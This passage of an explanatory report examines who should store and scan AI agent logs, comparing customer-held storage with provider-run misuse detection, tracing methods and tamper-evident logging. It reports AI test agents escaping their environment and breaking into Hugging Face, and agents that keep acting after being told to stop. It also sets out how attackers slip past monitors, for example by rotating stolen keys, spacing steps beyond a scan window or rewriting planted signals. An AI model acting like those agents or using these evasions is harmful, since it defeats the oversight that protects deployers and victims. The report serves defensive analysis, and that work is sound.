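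Those uses may be harmless, but a manager could also rank programmers by lines of code or read what someone asked an agent late at night. Prompts can reveal that an employee is ill, struggling with the work or preparing to leave.

Removing all names would defeat the purpose of the record, because the company needs to know who gave each approval. The manufacturer could keep names on approvals and replace them with codes in routine usage data. Anthropic suggests that companies worried about email addresses filter or redact them in their own systems. Internal audit could hold the list that links codes to people and open it only for a specific investigation, while managers would get team totals.

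Access to prompt text needs tighter limits. The company could restrict it to trained reviewers working on a particular case and log every time they open a conversation, much as Anthropic does when its own staff view customers' data. These limits also help keep the record complete, since employees who feel watched may switch to personal accounts that the company can't record.

### Small firms

A manufacturer with 40 employees probably has nobody to run a collector or read alerts at night. It may also be on a cheaper plan that provides fewer records. Claude's Team plan has no audit logs or Compliance API access, but it does allow telemetry exports from Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* confirms that it allows them from Cowork too.

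For firms with fewer than 50 users, *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan* recommends keeping sign-in logs, saving the provider's spending reports and exporting conversations after an incident. For firms with 50 to 150 users, it suggests adding a gateway and telemetry. The basic set-up costs little, but the conversation export omits deleted conversations, and a spending report can't show which tools an agent used.

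Headcount is a poor guide to what a firm should record. A firm of 40 whose agent can place orders for 48,000 euros needs a better log than a firm of 150 that uses AI to draft emails. If the smaller firm can keep only one good record, it should record approvals and orders, which its own systems already handle.

A small firm can pay someone else to run the rest. Elastic's hosted service accepts telemetry directly from Claude Code, so the firm doesn't need its own collector. The vendor has custody, but the contract can leave the other rights with the firm. Several firms could also share trained reviewers through a trade association. They would have to keep their logs separate, because members may be competitors that pay different prices for the same valves.

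Companies that keep their own agent telemetry take on work as well as control. Help Net Security points out that when Anthropic sends its misuse alerts to the customer, the customer has to staff the alert queue. A firm that can't do this is safer with a vendor that reads the alerts than with a private log that nobody checks.

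## Dividing ownership: customer storage with provider-run detection

The fifth position in the dispute is to split the rights over a trace, with the customer storing the records and the provider's software searching them. A company that keeps its records to itself may miss an attack that its model provider has already seen at other customers, but many banks, hospitals and law firms can't leave their data with the provider.

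Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September 2026, about three months after its 30-day retention rule took effect, and opened a public beta on 23 November. Wells Fargo, which helped Anthropic design the system, described it in the announcement: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August.

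### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer moves its purchasing agent to Claude Fable 5.2, and a thief then steals the agent's API key. Over several days, the thief uses the key to plan a break-in at another company.

The manufacturer must first apply for the safeguards. Completing the form does not guarantee access, according to the sign-up page, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*. If Anthropic accepts the application, the manufacturer sets up a storage bucket (a container for files) in its own Amazon or Google cloud account, along with an encryption key that it controls.

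The servers that run the model still process the text of each call in readable form to produce an answer. The system then moves the prompt and the response to the manufacturer's bucket. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls the stored material "Sealed Safety Data" and counts the arrangement as a form of zero data retention, although the customer must still keep the data for 30 days.

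The manufacturer's own telemetry could not capture the thief's calls, because they bypass its orchestration layer. But the calls use the manufacturer's API key, so their text should still end up in its storage bucket.

Anthropic's software then searches a rolling window of the stored traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It also looks for agents that exceed their users' intentions, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz cites Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most capable models, on "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean that each scan takes 15 minutes or covers 15 minutes of traffic. Help Net Security pointed out that Anthropic did not give the length of the rolling window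 when it announced the system. The length matters because, if the window is a week, a thief who waits eight days between steps will never have two steps in the window at once.

If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, which includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts (Abdullahi, *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*). A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the manufacturer can load it into its SIEM without copying confidential text there. The manufacturer's security team collects the case from the bucket or through an API, then uses the identifiers to find the transcripts.

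In the thief's case, a reviewer at the manufacturer would open the transcripts, find that no planner had asked these questions, and cancel the key. The manufacturer would then report its findings to Anthropic, and it has seven calendar days to respond. Anthropic also receives an alert and some metadata from the monitoring, but its staff can't open the transcripts.

Anthropic does not charge for the system. The customer pays its cloud company to store, read and write the data and to manage the key. Turow told Metz that Anthropic expects these fees to be "immaterial" next to what customers already pay for cloud storage. That is plausible, since prompts are mostly text, but the estimate leaves out the cost of the people who review the cases.

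Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own key and fully automated review. A manufacturer could therefore take custody of its data by moving it to its own bucket but leave human review on, which would still let Anthropic's staff read flagged conversations.

In September Anthropic promised that none of these options would change the model's behaviour, the price or the rate limits, but they do remove some features. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic refuses batches, which are large sets of requests that a customer submits together and whose results it collects later. A customer that uses its own key with the most capable models also loses structured outputs, which force the model's answers into a fixed format. Anthropic uses the same mechanism to enforce the format of tool calls, so the manufacturer might have to check for itself that place_order receives a number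 as the quantity.

The beta also excludes workspaces in the mode US healthcare companies use for patient data, although healthcare companies were among the more than 100 customers that advised on the design. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tested the system before the beta. Neither Abdullahi nor Help Net Security reports how many attacks the monitoring caught in those tests or how many false alarms it raised.

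### Amazon and Google as operators

When a customer buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data never leave its environment. Anthropic writes the detection software, Amazon or Google runs it, and the customer holds the storage bucket and the encryption key.

This arrangement protects the customer better than the direct one, at least against Anthropic. To read the manufacturer's prompts, Anthropic would need Amazon's help or a hidden function in its own software that Amazon failed to notice. When customers call Anthropic directly, Anthropic's own servers handle the traffic. Metz says the cloud service runs the scanning software but doesn't distinguish between the two arrangements, so a buyer should ask which company runs the scanner in its own case.

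AWS also monitors most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, but on less strict terms than those for Anthropic's Fable models. In November it kept only the OpenAI traffic that a classifier had flagged, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers could ask it to keep none.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives an example that concerns agents more than attackers. An agent may drift from its user's intentions over a long task, for instance by continuing to act after the user tells it to stop. If a planner told the purchasing agent to stop reordering valves and it placed three more orders, each model call might look ordinary on its own. Only software that compared the calls with the earlier instruction would find the problem.

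Private Safety Processing has two storage options. Customers with zero data retention keep the content on infrastructure they control. In the other option, which OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI stores the content, but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. In both cases, OpenAI's automated systems search for patterns across related interactions.

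When those systems find a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only the risk's category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the content even after it is flagged. The customer investigates using its own records and can send OpenAI the relevant conversations if it wants to appeal.

The one exception is images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps these and has staff review them, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report such material. According to The Next Web, the system is meant for eligible business and API customers and does not cover the consumer versions of ChatGPT.

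OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. Searches in early December found no evidence of either, so the August preview remains the main description of the system.

Metz reported in November that OpenAI was also testing a more ambitious approach, private inference, which would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model processes them. Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's system deal with what happens to the text afterwards. If private inference works, the provider would no longer be the one party that always receives the conversation in readable form.

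### Which rights moved to the customer

The table below applies the nine rights and duties to both systems. The Anthropic column assumes that the customer has turned on all three options.

| Right or duty | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing, as previewed |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Anthropic requires it for its most capable models | Not announced |
| Store | Customer, in its own cloud account | Customer, or OpenAI in the second option |
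| Hold the keys | Customer | Customer |
| Read | Customer's staff | Customer's staff; OpenAI's staff only for flagged images of apparent child abuse |
| Analyse | Anthropic's software, which Amazon or Google operates on some platforms | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Set retention | Anthropic sets a 30-day minimum | Not announced |
| Delete | Customer, after the 30 days | Customer, if it stores the content |
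| Disclose | Customer decides about transcripts; Anthropic gets alerts and metadata automatically | Customer decides about content; OpenAI gets the category and severity automatically |
| Answer for the record | Customer reviews each case and reports to Anthropic | Customer investigates, and can appeal |

The customer gains storage, keys and control over who reads the text, along with the work of reviewing flagged conversations.

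Both providers also decide what counts as misuse and can cut a customer off, and these powers matter as much as any row in the table. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a September article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, criticizes both companies for not disclosing their specific criteria. If the manufacturer hired someone to test its purchasing system for weaknesses, the test could look like a cyberattack, and the provider would have to judge it from a label.

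A clause in Anthropic's documentation makes the "Read" row less certain. For zero-retention arrangements in general, it allows Anthropic to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session, which is hard to reconcile with a system in which Anthropic keeps no copies. The clause may predate the new arrangement, but a bank's lawyers would want Anthropic to confirm that in writing.

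### How software can read what its maker cannot

A scanner can't read encrypted text until something decrypts it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that even when Anthropic or OpenAI promises that its staff can't see the data, its software still can. The promise therefore depends on whether anyone can use the software to extract the text.

The weakest protection is a company rule that forbids staff to look. Putting another company in charge of the machines is stronger, as on Bedrock. Confidential computing goes further by having the processor enforce the restriction. For monitoring, it could work as follows:

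1. The processor loads the scanner into a protected area of memory and encrypts that area, so that even the people who run the machine can't read it.
2. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the scanner's code and signs it with a key that the chip's manufacturer built in. This step is called remote attestation.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the customer has approved. It releases the decryption key only if they match.
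4. The scanner decrypts the transcripts inside the protected area and sends out only the alert.

If someone at the provider added code that copied the prompts elsewhere, the fingerprint would change and the scanner would not get the key.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the computing association USENIX, Tetali argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit those guarantees. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, so Private Safety Processing may well use these techniques, but OpenAI's August post mentions neither.

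Tetali also lists unsolved difficulties, including trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates may be the hardest, because a fingerprint proves which program ran but not that it is harmless, so someone has to read the code. If the provider publishes the code, attackers can study how to avoid detection. If an independent auditor reads it in confidence, the auditor has to review every new version, and a provider that discovers a new kind of attack will want to update its scanner within a day. Customers could approve every update automatically, but they would then lose most of the protection.

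Incidents and appeals are difficult for a related reason. When a scanner crashes or raises a false alarm, an engineer would normally look at the data that caused it, but nobody at the provider can do that if the system works as promised.

Even a genuine alert reveals something about the customer to the provider. If a system has 16 categories and four levels of severity, it can send 64 different alerts, so each one carries at most six bits of information (2⁶ = 64). That is far too little to contain a supply contract, but one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. A provider that secretly added a category for "customer is testing a rival's model" could learn that from the category alone. Customers therefore need to know what the categories are, as well as how much text an alert contains.

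Customers can check part of this in their cloud provider's audit log, which Anthropic says includes each use of their key. But the log can't show what the software did with the text after decrypting it. When *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

### When the customer does not cooperate

Customer review works well when the wrongdoer is a thief or a single employee, because the Safety Case goes to the security team, which knows the company's staff and projects and has a strong reason to stop the misuse. Separately, the software may miss attacks that are spread over several customers.

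A customer may also ignore the alert, and seven days is a long time to leave a stolen key in use. Anthropic's other safeguards still check each request in the meantime, and because Anthropic has its own alert, it could block the key without reading the transcripts. AWS tells Bedrock customers that it may suspend them if they don't answer its questions about suspected misuse, which it sends to the email address on the account. If that address belongs to someone who left the manufacturer last year, the company might not learn of the problem until AWS suspends it and its agent can no longer order valves.

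The customer can also withdraw the key. Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* describes being able to remove Anthropic's access as a benefit. With its ordinary storage, Anthropic can re-encrypt a copy of the data to keep an investigation going, but under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards it has no copy. It could still refuse new calls, as its API already does when an organisation without the required retention tries to use Fable 5. That would stop further misuse, but Anthropic would still be unable to read the evidence.

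The arrangement is weakest when the customer is the wrongdoer. If the manufacturer's owners used Claude to break into a competitor's systems, the Safety Case would go to those same owners. They could report that the break-in was an authorised security test and delete the transcripts after 30 days. Anthropic would have only a category, some metadata and the owners' word, and would have to either believe them or risk suspending an innocent company.

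OpenAI's appeals partly solve this problem, because an innocent customer can clear itself by sharing the conversations. But a refusal to share them is weak evidence of wrongdoing. A law firm defending an accused hacker, for example, may have had good reasons to ask Claude or ChatGPT alarming questions, and may have no right to show anyone the answers. Anthropic and OpenAI reduce the risk by limiting these systems to customers they consider eligible. That should exclude most criminal enterprises, but a respectable company that passes the check could still break the law.

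Customer storage creates a legal risk for honest customers too. A manufacturer that had full zero data retention and kept no prompts itself had none to hand over in a lawsuit. With customer storage, it has a month of them, including whatever the agent wrote about the supplier's prices. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that in the New York Times' copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never held their data. According to the article, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a court could obtain logs from a customer's account in a case against the AI company.

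### What stays outside both systems

Both systems monitor traffic to and from a model, which is only part of an agent's trace. In the purchasing run, eight of the fifteen spans were model calls. The manufacturer's bucket would hold the text of those eight, including the planner's request, the contract price and the manager's answer as the orchestration layer passed it on.

The bucket would lack the five spans that record tool runs and the two that tie the agent's and sub-agent's work together, so the scanner could miss a faulty order tool or a duplicated order. Without an independent record of permissions, the scanner also could not detect that the software had accepted an expired approval, though it could detect that an agent had written about getting around a spending limit. Calls to another company's model would not reach this bucket.

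Some data that Anthropic handles also fall outside the arrangement. Files that customers upload, the containers in which Claude runs code, and Anthropic's connector to outside tools have their own retention rules. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. Recent versions of Anthropic's web search use code execution by default, so a developer who lets the purchasing agent look up a supplier's credit rating could put data back on Anthropic's servers without seeing an error. The developer can prevent this by setting the search to run without code execution.

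Anthropic's hosted agent service, Claude Managed Agents, would give Anthropic both the model traffic and most of the orchestration trace, but it doesn't run sessions under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A customer that wants those safeguards therefore has to run the orchestration layer itself or get it from another vendor, and decide separately who keeps the trace.

Anthropic can also export OpenTelemetry spans to a service that the customer chooses, though this feature is still in beta. That service's retention and access rules then apply to the exported spans. If the manufacturer includes prompt text in the spans and sends them to an observability vendor, the vendor also holds the conversations that the manufacturer chose to keep in its own bucket.

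## Does safety need someone who sees across customers?

When each customer stores its own conversations, software can still search them for an attack that stays within one account. Model providers worry about attackers who spread their work over many accounts, because only a company that receives all the traffic could link the activity. Many deployers don't want any company to hold that much information about their business.

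Anthropic justifies its 30-day rule on the grounds that some attacks take many requests. That is a reason to analyse each customer's traffic over time, but not necessarily to pool traffic from different customers, because an attacker can send all the requests through a single account.

### How an attack hides among many accounts

Suppose a classifier wrongly marks one harmless request in 1,000 as suspicious. A harmless account that makes 500 requests a month would get 0.5 marks on average. The chance of it getting ten or more in a month is about one in six billion, so ten marks on one account are very unlikely to be due to chance.

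Suppose a thief has stolen API keys from ten companies, each of which makes about 500 requests of its own, and sends one suspicious request through each key. If 0.1% of harmless requests are marked by mistake, the chance that a harmless account has at least one mark is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. Among 10,000 such customers, about 3,900 would have a mark, so a single mark would not be enough to identify the thief's ten victims.

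Adding up the marks across all ten companies gives the provider only modest evidence. Together the companies make 5,000 requests, which should produce five false marks, and ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The provider gets a strong signal only if it can separate the thief's requests from everyone else's. If the thief sent 50 requests in all, from one network address, ten marks would be overwhelming evidence, because 50 harmless requests would produce 0.05 marks on average. The provider can use the network address to link the accounts without reading any prompts.

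These odds hold only if false marks occur at random, but in practice they cluster. A company testing its own security could get ten false marks in a morning, so even ten marks on one account justify a review rather than an automatic ban.

A victim can also detect the theft without statistics. If the manufacturer compares the calls made with its key against its own traces, a single call that none of its agents made shows that someone else has the key.

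### What the providers' threat reports show

Most of the public evidence comes from model providers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a larger operation, in which Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations, including government agencies and companies in energy, health and finance. A lead agent divided the work among other agents, and the system saved target lists and stolen credentials so the next session could continue. The group copied students' personal data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems.

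| Operation in the September report | Targets | Accounts used | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-speaking espionage group | Roughly 50 organisations | Several, which Anthropic banned | Not stated |
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
| Criminals attacking AI companies | Roughly 30 companies in about four days | Keys stolen from customers | Not stated |
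| French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, at least 14 breached | Keys stolen from customers | Not stated |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Supporters of one party | 29, all run by one person | Internal investigation |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Kenyan public | One | Tip from OpenAI |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Radio listeners | One | Tip from an outside research group |

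The last column is blank for the cyberattacks, where it matters most. Anthropic may have found them by comparing accounts, by spotting one bad request, or because a victim contacted the company. Anthropic says more about how it found the influence operations. Outside tips led to two of the nine in the report, and Anthropic credits its own detection or investigations for the other seven.

Anthropic is also reporting on its own performance. It chose the cases, which it calls its most notable, and it can't list the operations it missed, so nobody can work out a detection rate from these cases.

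The hacktivist case is the best example in the providers' favor. The hacktivist scanned the internet for exposed API keys and built a tool that rotated among them, so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The campaign ran for a month. Each owner could have found the misuse of its own key, but not the 42 targets or the other stolen keys.

A case from May 2026 gives more support to Anthropic's argument for retention. A classifier blocked a request for help with a virus researcher's grant application, which proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier needed to see only that one request. But when Anthropic investigated, it found a platform that served dozens of life scientists from countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude and had used a zero-retention service to hide their prompts. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the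 operator was back within days.

Pooling also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had been secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude. While investigating, Anthropic came across internal code and working passwords from several large companies. An engineer had typed them in, believing that a Moonshot model would process them.

Each of the 50 organisations in the espionage case could have recorded the break-in attempts on its own network, but it probably couldn't have told that the other 49 were under attack or that Claude was involved. A security vendor with many clients has a better chance of detecting a wider campaign. In July, two months before Anthropic's report, Microsoft described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests through Wi-Fi.

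Help Net Security uses the 50-organisation case to explain why Anthropic built monitoring for customer-held data. It is an odd example, because the attackers seem to have used their own accounts and so would have received the alert themselves.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had worked out alone, from more than 17,000 recorded events, how the attackers got in and which credentials they touched. It didn't know which model they used or who was running them.

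Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face built the reconstruction by matching its platform logs with the agents' logs from a code sandbox they had used.

OpenAI was the agents' model provider, platform operator and deployer, so no company could have had a better view of them. But according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity in its own systems on 19 July, six days after the last action in the reconstruction. At first, nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face.

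OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff told Hugging Face they had found its credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. A few matching identifiers were enough to link the two investigations without a shared pool of logs.

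This complicates the arguments of both providers and deployers. OpenAI had access to the agents' activity and still missed the attack while it was happening, so receiving all the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will search it for the right thing. Hugging Face's records alone didn't lead the company to OpenAI in time for its disclosure.

### Tracing an unknown agent to its account

Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to make such connections on purpose. Suppose an unknown agent keeps sending the valve supplier fake orders. The supplier has the messages but doesn't know whose agent wrote them. The model provider has the agent's account but doesn't know about the supplier. The proposed method has four steps:

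1. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal where the agent will read it. The supplier could put an invented case number in its reply.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the reply and sends the signal, with a narrow time window, to each participating model provider.
3. Each provider searches the model inputs from every session active in that window.
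4. The provider gets a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account, or give the result to the investigator.

The investigator never receives other customers' conversations, and customers don't have to register their agents in advance.

An invented case number works well against a careless operator. In the experiments, the provider recovered every code planted in a conversation. A criminal can defeat this method by having another model rewrite all incoming text. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the content's meaning or style. For conversations, they drew up 30 writing habits, secretly picked five at random and rewrote messages to include them. A session counted as a match if a classifier found at least three of the five. For web pages and hacking exercises, they required four out of five.

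| Setting | Found without evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions or pages that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the attacker knows the full list of possible signals and rewrites any that appear. This nearly defeats the method in conversations. However, in a test with nine signals, the rewriting also removed 28% of names and 27% of numbers, which a scammer's agent might need.

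At the 1.5% rate in the last column, 10,000 innocent conversations active in the time window would produce 150 false matches. A stricter rule that requires six of the nine signals to match cuts that to 20 but misses about a fifth of the real matches. The investigator could also repeat the test with new signals, although long and varied conversations may match by accident both times. The result is a list of leads, and suspending every account on it would mostly punish innocent people.

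The experiments were also easier than real life in some ways. A model wrote the conversations, and the hacking exercises were custom-made. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the signals easier to find.

The method works only if the provider has a log. It fails if the agent runs on the operator's own hardware, and an ordinary zero-retention account would leave nothing to search. If customers store the logs themselves, the provider's software would have to search every customer's bucket, and a guilty customer could withdraw its key before the search. The investigator also has to get the signal to the agent. That is simple if the agent answers messages, but otherwise the investigator has to guess where the agent will go next.

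Even a correct match may lead to the wrong person, because the key may have been stolen from its owner or the account may belong to a reseller that serves a dozen unrelated customers. In the Hugging Face case, the method could have worked only if OpenAI had searched its internal tests as well as its customers' traffic.

### When several companies' agents work together

Some failures involve no attacker. Suppose the valve supplier also uses an agent, which tells the manufacturer's agent that 200 of the 400 valves will arrive late. The manufacturer's agent thinks those 200 have been cancelled and orders 200 more. The supplier's agent treats the new order as extra demand, and the manufacturer ends up with 600 valves. Each company's log shows an agent responding sensibly to a message, so someone has to compare the two logs to find the misunderstanding.

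In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort multi-agent systems by how much governance the agents share. A company that runs all the agents can impose one logging policy. Companies that share a marketplace can agree on rules, but none can enforce them alone. On the open internet, an agent may deal with unknown parties that have not agreed to any common rules. Reid and colleagues warn that failures between agents can fall outside any single organisation's controls, and they list standards for agent identity as part of the infrastructure that is missing.

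The manufacturer and the supplier could create a joint trail without a joint database. Each would keep its own log, attach a shared identifier to every order, and agree in advance to exchange the matching entries in a dispute. Neither would have to reveal what it charges or pays anyone else. This should work between regular trading partners, whose contract can include these terms, but a one-off buyer on the open internet has little reason to agree to them.

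### Linking cases without pooling conversations

Companies already share indicators, which are technical clues such as network addresses, domain names and file names. OpenAI's tip about Kenya shows that one provider can pass a lead to another. Sharing indicators reveals little about ordinary customers, but someone has to detect the attacker first, and the attacker can then change addresses.

Providers can also correlate metadata, such as payment methods, network addresses and the timing of requests. Anthropic uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of fake accounts. The largest campaign it reports, which it attributes to Alibaba, used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A provider needs billing and network data to run its service, so it can correlate metadata even for customers whose prompts it doesn't keep.

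Stolen keys are harder to detect because the billing details are genuine. To catch a thief using ten stolen keys, the software that scans each customer's bucket could report every request it flags as suspicious to the provider, giving the time and network address but no text. If 10,000 customers each made 500 requests a month, about 5,000 requests would be flagged wrongly. Software could group the reports by address and look for clusters. Customers would give up some privacy, but far less than if the provider held their conversations.

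A careful thief would use a different address for each key and never send two related requests through the same key. Then only the meaning of the requests would connect them, and finding the connection would require software that compares text across customers. This is the strongest argument for pooling the content of conversations. But none of the cases Anthropic has published clearly required that, and until a provider documents a case that did, metadata and shared alerts are a better first choice.

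Incident reports from victims can also help link separate attacks. Hugging Face's public disclosure prompted OpenAI to contact the company the next day. If the 50 organisations in the espionage case had quickly reported what they saw to one body, that body might have recognised a single campaign without any data from Anthropic. Some companies are legally required to report incidents, but victims can report only the attacks they notice.

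To investigate a serious incident, someone may need to read the full records of several companies. OpenAI arranged for the research groups METR and Redwood Research to review its models' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. All three worked with OpenAI's cooperation. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports calls for fuller disclosure, including one from Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An investigator with a legal right to the records would not have to rely on a company's willingness to share them.

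Investigators also need tools that accept malicious code. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the code it submitted. It switched to an openly published model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

### The example of flight recorders

In aviation, operators have long kept their own recordings routinely, while outside investigators can get access to them. Airlines keep the flight data and cockpit voice recorders on their own aircraft, and many analyse the flight data to improve training and maintenance. After an accident in the United States, the airline must preserve the recorders until the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, takes custody of them. The board looks for causes and doesn't decide who pays. It may publish a transcript of the cockpit recording, but not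 the audio.

For agents, the manufacturer would normally keep its traces. After a serious incident, an investigator could collect them along with relevant records from the model provider and the supplier.

Since 2007, US airlines have contributed flight data, with identifying details removed, to a shared programme that looks for hazards common to several of them. One airline might dismiss a few unstable approaches to an airport as pilot error, but the combined data could show that the approach route is the cause. AI companies could pool data on agent failures in a similar way, although removing a company's secrets from a conversation is harder than removing a flight number from a table of speeds and altitudes.

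The comparison with flight recorders has limits. Regulators prescribe what a flight recorder must capture, but an agent's default settings may leave out the order it placed. Unlike a crash, a stolen key can go unnoticed for weeks, and an investigator who arrives afterwards can't stop an attack in progress. Agents would therefore still need live monitoring.

Recorders can also lose the evidence. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off before it recorded over the incident. A 30-day log also deletes old records. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations 11 days after the attack began. If they had taken six weeks, a 30-day log would have been useless unless someone had already stopped the deletion. An investigator of agent incidents would need the power to order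 every company involved to preserve its records as soon as there is a reasonable suspicion, before anyone knows whose agent it was.

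## Can a record be trusted when its keeper has a stake in it?

An investigator who collects logs from several companies still has to decide whether to believe the logs, since model providers, platform vendors, security vendors and deployers may each hold one that could embarrass them. Cryptography can expose a keeper that changes an old record, provided someone else holds a small piece of evidence, but it can't make the keeper record the truth to begin with.

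### How a hash chain works

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, or hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a slightly different text gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash stored with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

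Suppose again that the purchasing manager approves an order for 4,000 valves without reading the quantity. The log then contains three records, shown here with invented four-character hashes (real ones typically have 64 characters):

| Record | Text | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager approves 4,000 valves | H(start, record 1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent orders 4,000 valves | H(7c1e, record 2) = b093 |
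| 3 | Purchasing system accepts the order | H(b093, record 3) = 52fa |

Weeks later, the supplier sends an invoice for 480,000 euros. Someone at the manufacturer changes record 1 to "400 valves" to make it look as if the agent exceeded its approval. Anyone who recomputes the hashes gets e4d8 for record 1 instead of 7c1e, which exposes the edit. If that person also replaces the stored hash with e4d8, the mismatch moves to record 2, because record 2's hash, b093, was computed using 7c1e.

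But the editor can also recompute the hashes of records 2 and 3, which makes the whole chain valid again. A laptop could rebuild a chain of 4 million short records in seconds.

Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because if the editor deletes record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Digital signatures stop people without the signing key from forging records, but a company that signs its own log can sign the false version too.

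### Checkpoints that another party holds

To prevent this, the keeper can regularly give another party a checkpoint, a signed note of the number of records in the log and the latest hash. Suppose the manufacturer's accountants received "3 records, 52fa" on the day of the order. The rebuilt chain ends in a different hash and the shortened chain has only two records, so neither matches the checkpoint. The accountants learn nothing about valves or prices from it.

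*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes rules for such checkpoints to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A keeper that publishes checkpoints must announce how often it will send them, so that others can notice when one is missing. The outside party, or witness, must check that each checkpoint extends the last one it accepted. Mih calls a witness run by the keeper itself merely "a replica".

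Records written since the last checkpoint remain unprotected, but this matters little in a dispute over valves. With daily checkpoints, the manager would have about a day to alter her approval, and she probably wouldn't know she needed to until the valves arrived. She also couldn't invent an approval in April and date it to March, because the March checkpoints would not cover it.

A dishonest keeper could also maintain two logs from the start, one for the supplier and one for the tax authorities. Each would be valid on its own. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposes that the log's users pass its signed commitments to several auditors, who compare them. It also points out that nobody will detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. If the accountants file the checkpoints and never ask for the log, the manufacturer could alter it without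 being caught.

### Proving one record among 4 million

To check an old record in a hash chain against the latest checkpoint, an auditor has to work through every later link. A Merkle tree makes this much faster. The keeper hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With four records, the tree looks like this:

```
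                 root
               /      \
         H(1,2)        H(3,4)
         /    \        /    \
      H(1)   H(2)   H(3)   H(4)
```

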